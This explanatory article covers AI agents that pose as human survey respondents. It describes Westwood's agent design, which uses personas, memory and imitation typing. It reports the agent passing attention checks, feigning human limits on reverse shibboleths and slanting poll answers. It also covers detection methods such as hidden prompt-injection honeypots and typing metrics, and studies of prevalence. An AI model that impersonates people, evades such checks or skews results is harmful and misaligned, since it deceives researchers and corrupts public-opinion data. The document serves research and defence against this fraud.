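# AI agents posing as people in online surveys

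## What is an AI survey respondent, and how does it work?

An AI respondent is a software agent that completes a whole survey in place of a person. It combines a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with software that lets it read and operate web pages. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one that he calls an "autonomous synthetic respondent". He reported the results in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), published that November in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. How much such agents threaten a survey depends a good deal on how it recruits respondents.

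### How online surveys get their answers

Many online surveys draw on an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for pay, rather than being chosen at random from the population. Someone might join through an advertisement on social media and collect a small reward for each completed survey. Researchers buy answers from the company that runs the panel, or from a marketplace that resells respondents from several suppliers. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, noted in 2020 that most of those suppliers are opt-in panels. A respondent can therefore reach researchers through more than one company. Mercer (2026), *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, compared ways of screening out bad answers. According to the Pew Research Center's description of the method, the firm CloudResearch supplied the 11,114 respondents, who came originally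 from a marketplace belonging to another firm, Cint.

Some panels run the entire survey on their own software. Others send respondents a link to an outside platform such as Qualtrics, where the researcher has built the questionnaire. Westwood thinks panels that run their own surveys are better placed to catch fraud, because a panel cannot watch what its members do on another platform.

For a probability sample, the pollster starts from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as postal addresses, selects some entries at random and only then invites people, so nobody can volunteer. The pollster knows each address's chance of selection but, as Pew Research Center's *Assessing the accuracy of estimates for U.S. adults* points out, not the chance that the person who lives there will agree to join. Some panels of this type give each invited person a unique PIN to enter the survey.

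People in a probability sample also mostly answer online, and nothing stops them from using a chatbot. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees survey methods at Pew, concedes this in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on AI and bogus respondents, but argues that the important difference is scale. In her example, a fraudster runs five bot accounts on opt-in panels, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey, and earns $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's own panel has one account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and receives an average of $11 for each, so using AI to answer them would earn about $22 a month. Pew has an obvious interest in this comparison, and the $30,000 figure depends on no panel noticing an account that answers 200 surveys a day. But even a hundredth of that amount would be $300, more than ten times what the Pew panelist would earn.

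### What quality control looks for

Survey fraud is much older than language models. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a literature review by a US research institute, cites a 2005 study of sexual behaviour in which 11% of responses were fraudulent, enough to change which results were statistically significant. Some fraud came from simple scripted bots, which fill in forms without understanding them, but a lot of it came from people. The psychologist Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, and his colleagues investigated accounts with a record of bad data on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. When shown pictures of objects such as an eggplant, 96% of these respondents gave the Indian-English name ("brinjal"), although they had entered surveys aimed at Americans. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The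 Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026), the team then held video calls with suspected bots, found that they were people, and came across Facebook posts offering worker accounts for sale.

Researchers could rely on a rule of thumb to guard against hurried people and crude scripts. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) states it as "Careful, coherent responding is good data." The rule depends on an assumption that Westwood states as "a coherent response is a human response". Researchers rarely had to defend this assumption, because only humans could produce coherent responses for most of the history of online surveys.

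The oldest checks are designed to catch bad answers. An attention check is a question with a known right answer, such as an instruction to select a particular option, and it catches people or programs that do not read. An impossible-claim question asks about something that cannot be true, such as whether the respondent has visited the moon or lives in Roscoville, Alabama, a town that does not exist. It catches people who race through surveys for money, because they tend to say yes to everything, which helps them qualify for more surveys. A language model reads the instruction and has no particular tendency to say yes, so it gives good answers, and Westwood's agent passed these checks nearly every time.

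Newer checks look for answers that are too good. A shibboleth is a question that members of the target group should get right. A reverse shibboleth is a task that is easy for an AI model but hard for nearly all people, so success suggests that the respondent is a machine. Westwood's examples include quoting the Constitution exactly and writing code in Fortran, a programming language from the 1950s. However, an agent instructed to imitate human limits can decline the task, as most people would. A hidden-instruction check avoids this problem by placing transparent or white text on the page, which software can read but people do not see. The text tells an AI agent to give an unlikely answer, and any respondent who gives it is probably an AI agent. Researchers also call this a prompt injection test or a honeypot, although "honeypot" can also mean an older check that uses a hidden question only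 a script would fill in.

Two further checks do not use the content of the answer. Typing metrics are records of keystrokes, typing rhythm and pasting, which researchers use to judge whether a person typed the text. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, flag typing that is unusually fast or even, answers with too few keystrokes, and pasting patterns that do not look human, while allowing for autocomplete. They also use version 3 of reCAPTCHA, Google's bot-detection service, which runs in the background, without a puzzle, and scores how likely a visitor is to be human.

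### Three kinds of AI involvement

Discussions of "AI in surveys" tend to lump together activities that take quite different amounts of effort. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accuse Westwood of doing this and propose three categories.

In the mildest case, a real person takes the survey but gives some AI-assisted answers, which are produced with a chatbot. These are typically answers to open-ended questions, which ask for a reply in the respondent's own words. The motive may not be fraud. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) mention people who want a translation or more fluent prose, as well as people who want to finish sooner.

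A person can also give an agent the link to a survey and have it complete the survey for them. This no longer takes programming skill. Zhang and colleagues got three commercial agents through a full survey with a short set of written instructions. Two of them, ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, are web browsers with an agent built in, and the third is called Manus.

The most demanding case is an agent that holds its own panel account and takes surveys unaided for months, because it has to do much more than answer well. According to Rothschild and colleagues, platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep a persistent identity for each member, a profile of their behaviour across many surveys, and data on their device. The platforms also search for anomalies across the whole membership, so they could detect a hundred accounts by their shared habits.

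In Westwood's demonstration, the AI agent was handed the survey. Litman says that getting into a survey on a live platform is as different from this as robbing a bank vault is from robbing a piggy bank. These critics have interests at stake. Litman's company sells respondents, and of the reply's five signatories, one works for Prolific and another used to advise it. PNAS rejected the reply in May 2026. But the distinction still holds, and Westwood accepts that an attacker would have to create or acquire accounts, which the panel would then have to pick for the survey.

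A real panel member with a long honest history can start handing surveys to a browser agent, a case that falls between the categories. An identity check at sign-up would not catch this, because the member's identity is real. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, treat this as the typical situation, in which survey participants hope to earn a few dollars while an agent does their work. NORC's review also describes fraudsters who answer the screening questions by hand and then use a bot for the rest. Rilla and colleagues treat AI involvement as a continuum with no clear cutoffs. That seems the better description for detecting AI in a single completed survey, but the account matters more for estimating how much damage one fraudster can do, since a person with one verified account can spoil only a limited number of surveys.

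"Silicon sampling" is a separate practice in which researchers openly ask a language model what the public would say instead of interviewing people. Pew tested it with simulated respondents it calls digital twins. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), reports that they also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups.

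Unlike a silicon sample, which fails if its totals are wrong, an AI respondent only has to give answers that look reasonable on each questionnaire. Westwood says explicitly that he did not aim to reproduce the population's distribution of opinion. If an agent's answers differ from the public's and still go undetected, the survey's results become less accurate. Tchernichovski and Jacoby give the example of an agent that can write fluently about a shampoo it has never used.

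### Inside Westwood's agent

The agent is a program with two layers. One handles the survey page, and the other, which Westwood calls the reasoning engine, sends each question to a language model and gets an answer back. He used o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from spring 2025, for the main experiments, but the design also works with models from other companies or one that runs on the user's own computer.

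Before a survey begins, the program creates a persona with an age, gender, race, level of education, household income, state and political party. It picks these at random, with probabilities that follow Census estimates, so a batch of personas looks roughly like a cross-section of the country. Then it works through the survey in a loop.

1. The page layer takes the code of the web page, and a language model picks out each question and its response options.
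2. The program identifies the type of question, such as single choice or free text. If a passage only gives information, the program stores it in memory.
3. It converts pictures and video into words, by describing the images and transcribing the sound.
4. It bundles the question with the persona and with every earlier question and answer, and the language model selects or writes a response.
5. The page layer enters the response in the form, imitating a person's reading time, mouse movement and typing, and the loop starts again.

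Westwood's agent doesn't need to know the questionnaire in advance, because it works from one general set of instructions. A scripted bot, by contrast, needs a rule for each question, or it answers without regard to what the question asks. Westwood adjusted the agent's instructions on two groups of questions, then kept them unchanged for the other experiments.

The answers are believable mainly because the model has a fixed persona and a memory of its earlier answers. Without them, it might answer as a retired widow on one page and a student on the next, and any single answer would look fine while the questionnaire as a whole would not. A fixed persona also lets the model fill in details that nobody supplied. Westwood never assigned a rent, but personas in the lowest income bracket reported paying $591 a month on average and those in the highest $2,154. Memory helps keep later answers consistent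 with such details. Personas who had reported a rent under $1,000 went on to report 1.71 bathrooms on average, against 2.68 for those paying over $3,000, though some of this difference may come straight from the assigned income.

An AI respondent can give answers about family that fit both its persona's age and each other. Personas aged 35 to 44 reported about two children and nearly four hours a week at children's sporting events, the most of any age group. Those over 65 reported about three children and no hours at such events. Westwood had the model write out reasons for its answers. For one 88-year-old persona, it explained the first answer with "I'm a grandmother age 88 and I had three children" and the second by saying that the children had grown up. Comparing the two answers would not reveal a contradiction.

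The same mechanism adjusts what the persona appears to know. Personas with a postgraduate degree got 95.5% of state capitals right, while those who had not finished high school got 30.0%. Misspellings in written answers were over three times as common among the least educated personas as among the college-educated. But Westwood acknowledges that the overall score on capitals, 74.8%, is too high for ordinary Americans. On the Need for Chaos scale, a questionnaire that measures a person's appetite for disorder, the model also never endorsed two of the statements, whichever persona it had. He suspects that the model's safety training prevented it from doing so.

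The answers are also too consistent in some ways. No persona under 30 owned a home, and every persona over 65 spent zero hours at children's sports, whereas some real people in their twenties own homes and some real 70-year-olds had children late in life. The agent repeatedly gives the likely answer for a type of person. Checking one questionnaire at a time would miss this pattern, but an analyst with several hundred might notice it. Westwood did not compare his data with a large human sample and does not claim that the two would match.

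To save time, Westwood generated nearly all these answers with the reasoning engine alone, without the slower layer that fills in the form. He documented the complete process, including entry into Qualtrics, with an example in the paper's supplement. He published the code for generating and analysing the answers but withheld the scripts that submit them. The figures on rent and children are therefore good evidence of what a language model can do with a persona and a memory, but very weak evidence of whether the imitation typing would get past a panel that was checking for it.

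## What did Westwood's tests show about polls and experiments?

Westwood ran each core test 300 times and gave the agent a new random persona each time. He used 139 questions and evaluated 43,800 answers. He also repeated some tasks on nine models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, to show that the results did not depend on one company's product. All nine are well over a year old, so a current model would probably do at least as well at giving good answers, which is the part he tested.

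### The quality checks

The agent took each of 20 attention checks 300 times. It made 10 errors in those 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%, and passed 18 of the 20 checks every time.

Some press coverage applied this number too broadly. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported that the agent "evaded detection 99.8 percent of the time". The published abstract, reproduced in full in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), gives it as the pass rate on "6,000 trials of standard attention checks". It does not cover all 43,800 answers or measure how often the agent evades detection in general.

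Attention checks are the easiest checks for a language model to pass. Westwood took his from four papers published between 2014 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and only one of the four was meant to help detect AI. Checks on how a respondent uses the page can be harder to pass. Zhang and colleagues gave commercial agents an expanded version of Westwood's instructions and let them work without human help, and typing metrics alone flagged every completed survey. Those agents lacked Westwood's imitation typing, so this did not test his program, but he did not report testing it against typing metrics either.

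His agent also did well on the other kinds of question. It never made an impossible claim, such as having gone two weeks without sleep. One item told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. Seven of the nine models that Westwood tried on this item also posed as human.

The agent declined 97.7% of the reverse shibboleths. It always refused to write Fortran or recite the Constitution, but it attempted a calculus problem in 11.7% of trials, mostly when its persona had a postgraduate degree. This result deserves less weight than the results on attention checks, because Westwood had tuned the agent's instructions on reverse shibboleths and one other group of questions.

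The agent's weak spots were mostly answers that were too good or too uniform, such as its 74.8% score on state capitals. On the Need for Cognition scale, which measures how much a person enjoys thinking, its answers had an internal consistency of 0.99 out of a possible 1. Each item almost perfectly predicted the others, and real people are rarely that consistent. On the Need for Chaos scale, where it refused to endorse two items, it averaged 1.14 on a scale from 1 to 7. Westwood found that a simple edit to the instructions fixed the refusals, but he kept the original result to avoid tailoring the agent to the test.

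Westwood didn't give people the same questions as the agent, so it is hard to say what a normal score would have been. Zhang and colleagues gave their own set of checks to 211 people in person, and more than 16% of them failed some. A perfect score may therefore be a sign that a respondent isn't human. Most of Westwood's runs also skipped the form-filling layer, and none tested whether the agent could remain in a survey panel.

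### Slanting the answers

Westwood then tried to make the agent give false answers for a political purpose. When he asked it to name America's main military rival, it named China 86.3% of the time and Russia 13.7%. After he added one sentence telling it never to answer in a way that was negative toward China, it named China 11.7% of the time and Russia 88.0%.

For political polls he used two sentences, which told the agent to favour one party but to go on reporting its own partisanship accurately. The mix of Democrats, Republicans and independents among the personas barely changed. Their opinions changed almost completely:

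| | No instruction | Pro-Republican | Pro-Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump | 34% | 98.3% | 0% |
| Would vote Republican in 2028 | 38.3% | 97.3% | 1% |

Westwood's approval figures are the total share who approve, although he calls them "net approval". In polling, that term normally means the share who approve minus the share who disapprove, which was about −30 without any instruction.

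These swings are not very surprising, since language models are built to follow instructions. The useful finding is that a Democratic persona still called itself a Democrat while giving Republican answers, which matters when a pollster weights the sample.

The answers in the column without an instruction also favor one side, with the Democrat leading the 2028 question by 56.3% to 38.3%. Someone who runs agents only for the money could therefore tilt a poll by accident. If agents like this made up 5% of the respondents in an otherwise tied poll, they would give the Democrat a lead of 0.9 points. FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) describes a similar problem in a test by the polling analyst G. Elliott Morris and the survey firm Verasight. Across several models, simulated respondents missed the real figures for Trump approval and the congressional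 vote by between 4 and 23 points.

### How many false answers flip a poll

Suppose a poll has n genuine answers and the leader is ahead by L, written as a fraction. The leader then has nL more answers than the trailing candidate. If an attacker adds k answers that all favour the trailing candidate, the lead becomes

(nL − k) / (n + k)

which reaches zero when k = nL. For 1,500 people and a 2-point lead, that is 1,500 × 0.02 = 30 answers. One more puts the other candidate in front.

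Westwood calculated how many false answers would have to be added to flip the leader in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls had 1,599 respondents on average, and the number needed ranged from 10 to 52. At the average sample size, those numbers correspond to leads of about 0.6 and 3.3 points. They are small mostly because the race was close. Erasing a 10-point lead in a poll of 1,500 would take 150 false answers, about 9% of the enlarged sample.

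Westwood also calculated that 55 to 97 fake answers would put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. In the poll of 1,500, the margin of error on one candidate's share is about 2.5 points, and it takes about 70 fake answers to turn a 2-point deficit into a lead of that size, which is within Westwood's range. But the margin of error on a *lead* is nearly twice as large, because one candidate's gain is usually the other's loss. An attacker would need about 110 fake answers to exceed it. This is still only 7% of the sample, but it is well above the figure in the headlines.

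A polling average offers limited protection. Westwood simulated an attacker who gets into five polls out of ten and adds fewer than 30 answers to each of those five samples of 1,500. Each affected poll moves by about 2 points and the average of all ten by about 1, which is enough to make a narrow lead look like a tie. None of the five stands out, because untampered polls of this size often differ by more than 2 points. Averaging doesn't remove the shift, because ordinary errors tend to cancel out but the fake answers all move the results in the same direction.

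### What weighting and panel selection change

The arithmetic so far gives every answer equal weight. Pollsters weight their samples so that groups with too few respondents count for more, and many weight by how people say they voted last time. The Marquette Law School Poll (2024) used recalled vote and party identification to weight its national survey that October. Change Research's *AAPOR Methodology Statement* (2024) lists the 2020 presidential vote as a weighting variable, along with age, gender, education and race.

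Weighting of this type can almost stop an attack or make it worse, depending on how the false respondents say they voted in the past. For example, a tied poll of 1,500 might give half the weight to people who voted for Biden in 2020 and half to people who voted for Trump, with 95% of each group staying with their party. An attacker then adds 30 answers for the Republican.

| What the 30 say about 2020 | Republican lead after weighting |
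|---|---|
| All voted for Trump | 0.2 points |
| Half voted for Trump, half for Biden | 2.0 points |
| All voted for Biden | 3.7 points |

Without weighting, the lead would be 2.0 points. False Trump voters have very little effect, because the weights hold their group at half the total and they mostly displace genuine Trump voters who would have given the same answer. False Biden voters have more effect because they displace people who would have voted the other way. An agent with Westwood's instructions would probably produce a result near the middle row, since its personas keep a realistic mix of parties whichever side they are told to help, but he did not run this test. An attacker aiming for the bottom row would also risk detection, because defections among Biden voters would rise from 5% to almost 9%, which a careful analyst might question.

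Panel selection is the bigger obstacle. Thirty answers require more than thirty accounts, because a panel invites only some of its members to each survey. If a panel has 100,000 members and one in ten responds to an invitation, it must invite 15,000 of them, or 15%, to get 1,500 answers. An attacker whose accounts always respond would need about 200 of them to expect 30 in the sample. That is possible, but harder than running a script 30 times, and it gives the panel 200 suspicious accounts to detect. Westwood thinks that samples drawn by random phone dialling or from postal addresses are probably immune. He considers "river" samples, which recruit whoever clicks on a link, the most exposed.

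### Experiments and demand effects

A survey experiment randomly gives people different versions of a question and compares the answers. Researchers who run them have long worried about demand effects, in which respondents guess what a study is testing and answer to fit it. Westwood suspected that a language model, trained on a great deal of social science, would be especially good at guessing what a study is testing.

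He tested this with a well-known experiment from Tomz and Weeks's *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013). Respondents read about a country that is developing nuclear weapons and say whether the United States should attack it. Some read that the country is a democracy and others that it is not. The hypothesis is that people are less willing to attack a democracy.

The agent identified the hypothesis in 84.7% of trials in one version and 96.3% in the other. Its answers also supported the hypothesis much more strongly than people's do. It favoured a strike in 57% of trials when the country was not a democracy and in 23% when it was, an effect of about 34 points. That was 24.4 points larger than the effect in a human replication and 22.2 points larger than in the original study. Westwood also ran an experiment on whether people judge welfare recipients who seem unlucky more kindly than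 those who seem lazy. The agent's effect in that experiment was only 3 points larger than the human one.

The human replication comes from Mummolo and Peterson's *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2018). Across their experiments, people given no hint picked the right hypothesis from a list 33% of the time on average. The researchers told a random part of the sample the hypothesis and checked whether the treatment effect was larger in that group than in the rest. With more than 12,000 respondents, they found no difference on average, even when they offered some people a 25-cent bonus for confirming the hypothesis. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth tested 11 standard economics tasks and also concluded that demand effects in people are probably modest.

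Westwood did not run the equivalent comparison on his agent, so he showed that it can guess the hypothesis and that it exaggerates the effect, but not that the guess causes the exaggeration. The agent's tendency to give the most likely answer for its persona could also explain the exaggeration, since opposing a strike on a democracy is a very likely answer. The agent almost never chose the middle option, neither favouring nor opposing a strike, which at least a fifth of the human respondents picked. Respondents who always take a side will produce larger differences between the two versions, whether or not they are trying to please the researcher.

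For someone analysing contaminated data, the cause matters less than the size of the error, which is easy to work out. Let p be the share of respondents who are AI. If random assignment spreads them evenly over the versions, the measured effect is (1 − p) × human effect + p × AI effect. Subtracting the human effect leaves

bias = p × (AI effect − human effect)

With 5% AI respondents, the measured effect in the democratic-peace experiment rises by 0.05 × 24.4, or about 1.2 points, so an effect of about 9 points looks like one of 10.5. The effect in the welfare experiment rises by 0.15 points, too little to notice. In a study with 3,000 people, chance alone can move such an effect by about 3.6 points in either direction.

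The AI effect is hard to know in advance, and research on simulated respondents suggests that no single correction would work. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a general tendency of language models to overestimate behavioural effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that some models reproduced the direction of human effects while others exaggerated or distorted their size. The bias may be small in many studies, though. According to QUT, an Australian university, research in Nature led by Ashwini Ashokkumar found that models such as GPT-4 predict the outcomes of many experiments surprisingly well.

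A researcher also can't judge the danger by how realistic the answers look. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li, 2026) compared simulated answers with those of 59,508 people in 62 countries. Models whose answers more closely resembled people's were not much better at estimating the treatment effect.

### Bias or noise?

Westwood argues that AI respondents are worse than simple bots and inattentive people because they add systematic bias rather than random noise. The formula partly supports this. A respondent who ignores the treatment has an effect of zero, so if 10% of a sample ignores it, a true effect of 0.40 shrinks to 0.36. This is also a bias, but it is predictably toward zero, and a researcher can make up for the lost statistical power with about 23% more respondents. An AI agent that ignored the treatment would do the same harm as a bot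 that clicked at random.

When the true effect is zero, agents that respond to the treatment can create a false effect, which random clicking does not do on average. In the study with 3,000 people, agents with the 34-point effect from the democratic-peace experiment would have to make up about 11% of the sample for their bias alone to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a larger sample, a smaller share would be enough, because the margin of error shrinks while the bias stays the same.

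The contrast between AI agents and older fraud is much weaker for polls. Mercer surveyed people just after the 2024 election and found Trump and Harris tied. Removing everyone who failed a set of impossible-claim questions put Harris 3 points ahead, and a commercial prescreening system put her 6 ahead. The bogus respondents had favoured Trump, and the order of the names was random, so they weren't just clicking on the first one. People who answered "yes" to nearly everything backed him by 30 points. In an earlier study about the 2020 election, the same type of respondent had favoured Biden by 34 to 51 points. Mercer guesses that many of them name the winner. The data are from November 2024, and he classed only 1% of the open-ended answers as probably AI-written, so ordinary fraud was probably enough to move a national vote estimate by several points.

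Zhang and colleagues found a shift in real data that may come from AI. They asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 in a sample from Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people surveyed in person. After they removed responses their tests had flagged as possible AI, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and the gap was no longer statistically significant. This question was well suited to revealing a shift, because people who use an agent to complete surveys have a reason to call the practice acceptable. Some of the flagged respondents may also have been people who pasted their answers.

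## How common are AI respondents in real surveys?

Zhang and colleagues ran a survey on seven commercial platforms to estimate how many respondents were AI agents, and published the results in PNAS in October 2026. The inflated ethics rating on Mechanical Turk came from this survey. Their estimate is the best so far because they work at universities rather than panel companies and first checked how often real people fail the tests they used. Other estimates range from 0.01% to 68%, mostly because the studies counted different things.

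### Seven platforms and five useful tests

Zhang and colleagues started with 12 tests. They tried them on 211 people who took the survey in person with research assistants, and on three commercial agents with instructions of under 150 words. A useful test had to be one that fewer than 2% of the people failed and more than 40% of the agents did. Five qualified:

- typing metrics
- a reverse shibboleth in several parts
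- a hidden-instruction check on a multiple-choice question
- a hidden-instruction check on a written answer
- reCAPTCHA v3

The researchers counted anyone who failed at least one of the five as possible AI. All the surveys that the commercial agents completed with the simple instructions failed, and so did 2.4% of the people. This false-positive rate matters most on platforms where few respondents fail. Suppose a share p of a platform's respondents are AI, the tests catch all of them, and 2.4% of everyone else fail by mistake. Then the observed rate is p + (1 − p) × 2.4%, which gives

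p = (observed rate − 2.4%) / (100% − 2.4%)

The table applies this correction to the failure rates that Zhang and colleagues reported.

| Platform | Respondents | Failed any of the five tests | After correction | Failed typing metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% | 6.4% | 3.8% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% | 8.6% | 5.4% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% | 9.6% | 7.9% |
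| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% | 17.6% | 11.8% |
| Mechanical Turk, via CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% | 39.5% | 37.0% |

These are small samples. Prolific's 6.0% is 12 people, which is not significantly different from the rate among people tested in person, so the true share of AI there could be zero. Mechanical Turk's rate is far too high for chance to explain. (Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers at the end of July 2026.)

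The correction also makes two assumptions that are probably wrong, and they skew the estimate in opposite directions. The first is that no AI respondent passes all five tests. If some do, the true share is higher. The second is that people at home fail as rarely as people sitting with a research assistant. People at home can easily look up an answer or paste one in, and the formula counts everyone who fails for that reason as AI, which makes the estimate too high.

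The last column of the table helps separate agents from people who cut corners. Typing metrics alone flagged every agent that worked without human help, except one whose designer knew the tests, and flagged none of the people tested in person. On Prolific, they flagged three of 200 respondents. The other nine who failed typed like people but failed something else, in most cases the hidden instruction in the multiple-choice question. A person who copied that question into a chatbot and clicked on the suggested answer would fail the same way, but would be giving an AI-assisted answer rather than being an AI respondent. On Mechanical Turk, by contrast, 37 of the 41 who failed did so on typing.

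Better agents might still have gone undetected, so Zhang and colleagues asked independent experts to build some. Six agents came from designers who had not seen the survey, and the tests detected them every time. The designer of a seventh knew all the tests and could practise on the survey. That agent was never detected, although its designer did not try to get around reCAPTCHA, because that would have broken the terms of use. It took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. People working with the ChatGPT Atlas browser also escaped detection in a third of their attempts, though a flaw in the survey's design may have helped them.

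### What other studies counted

A study funded by Prolific, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), found far fewer agents. It covered 5,200 respondents recruited from 10 platforms. Its main detector, which automatically checks the software environment in which a person or program takes the survey, flagged 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less on every other platform.

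The flagged responses were also poor. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* quotes Andrew Gordon, the lead author and a Prolific researcher, describing them as "low consistency, low comprehension, low honesty". Three AI chatbots that his team ran through the survey did better than people on nearly every measure, so he concludes that most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts. Zhang and colleagues' typing metrics would probably flag such scripts too, so even their 37% on Mechanical Turk may include many bots that don't use a language model.

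Two of the Prolific study's seven authors work for the company, a third used to advise it, and the detector is a Prolific product. In a trial, the detector correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by five AI agents and all 124 completed by people. But a detector that misses about 2% of surveys completed by such agents could still catch all 125, and four of the five agents were ordinary commercial products not built to evade it.

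Westwood told Retraction Watch that he had declined an invitation to collaborate on the study. He pointed to Prolific's financial stake in the result and said that outsiders cannot verify it because the company has not given other researchers access to the detector. In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon invites Westwood to run his agent against Prolific's checks. That test would be worth doing, but it would cover only one agent and would not let outsiders measure how often the detector is wrong.

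The rate of 1% or less on Prolific itself has some independent support, since Zhang and colleagues flagged a similar 1.5% based on typing. The low rates elsewhere are harder to reconcile with the 8–12% who failed typing metrics on Cint, Clickworker and Qualtrics, although some of those respondents were presumably people who pasted their answers. Retraction Watch reports that the Prolific study used participants with high approval ratings, which would tend to lower its rates.

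Some studies look for human participants who use AI to help write their answers, rather than for AI agents. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, recorded the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. Their software flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of the answer, and the researchers then checked by hand whether the person could have typed it. About 9% of the participants submitted text they could not have typed, even though the studies included measures to discourage this. These participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others and were more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, so some may have been using proxy connections. The keystrokes don't show whether the text came from a chatbot, a website or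 another person.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) uses chat histories donated by 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least once a week. The researchers matched the chats by time with the workers' submissions to studies, and used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had contributed to the answers. They found that it had contributed to 7,100 of 712,930 submissions (1.00%) between December 2022 and February 2026, with no detectable increase over that period.

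Yet 68.4% of the same workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. Both figures can be true because the average worker had made about 1,750 submissions. 21 workers, 5% of the total, made 64% of the assisted submissions, more than 200 each. The other workers averaged fewer than seven each.

Sehgal and colleagues' figure could be too low, because about three quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month, and the data didn't include chats with those services. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the sample was a regular ChatGPT user. The figure is also not an estimate of AI respondents. In 40% of the assisted submissions, the worker had only one exchange with ChatGPT, which suggests that workers mostly asked for help with particular answers.

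Prolific appears in enough of these studies to show how much the measure matters:

| Measure | Rate on Prolific |
|---|---|
| AI agents, according to Prolific's detector (Gordon and colleagues) | 1% or less |
| Submissions with help from ChatGPT (Sehgal and colleagues) | 1.00% |
| Respondents who failed any of five AI tests (Zhang and colleagues) | 6.0% |
| Participants with text they could not have typed (Asher and colleagues) | about 9% |
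| Participants who copied or pasted on one page (Rilla and colleagues) | 45% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users who had ever used it on a study (Sehgal and colleagues) | 68.4% |

The 45% figure comes from a pilot study in which Rilla and colleagues tracked copying and pasting on a page with an open-ended question. A chatbot had obviously written some of the answers, but people also copy and paste for other reasons. The preprint, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), presents the number as an illustration rather than a finding. In the main study, only 0.2% of participants failed a reCAPTCHA checkpoint, a much narrower test than tracking copying and pasting.

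Asher and colleagues' estimate of 9% is also higher than Sehgal and colleagues' 1% because of the tasks involved. The 9% comes from three studies that asked for written answers, where a chatbot saves the most effort, while the 1% is an average over more than 127,000 studies. A researcher planning a survey with several essay questions should probably expect a rate closer to 9%.

The lowest estimate comes from the polling company Morning Consult. In *Are LLMs Taking Online Surveys?*, presented in May 2025, Martherus searched 30 days of the company's interviews for signs of Operator, an early OpenAI agent, and found them in about 0.01%. This figure is a minimum because the search covered only one agent and relied partly on recognising the data centres it connected from.

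None of these studies has data from after August 2026, so they miss any effect of the consumer agents that companies launched that autumn. Those agents could make it easier for ordinary panel members to have AI complete a whole survey for them. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

### The dispute in PNAS

The argument over prevalence began before most of these figures came out. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suggested in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* that bots had reached experiments that measure reaction times in milliseconds. They had tested 39 Prolific participants on a Posner cueing task, in which a cue hints at where a target will appear on screen.

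Human reaction times usually have a long tail of slow responses. They also vary more when they are slower on average, and each one tends to resemble the one before. The researchers simulated bots by drawing reaction times from a bell curve, without these features, and several participants' reaction times looked similar to the simulated ones.

This is weak evidence. Nobody knew whether any of the 39 was a bot, and the simulation was a guess at how a bot would behave. The three suspicious signs also did not all occur in the same participants. Van der Stigchel and colleagues took this to mean that some bots are more sophisticated than others, but chance could produce the same pattern. If each sign wrongly flagged 5% of people, 39 human participants would produce about six false alarms. A reply, *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, compared the data with results from a similar task that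 people had done offline and concluded that the concerns were unfounded.

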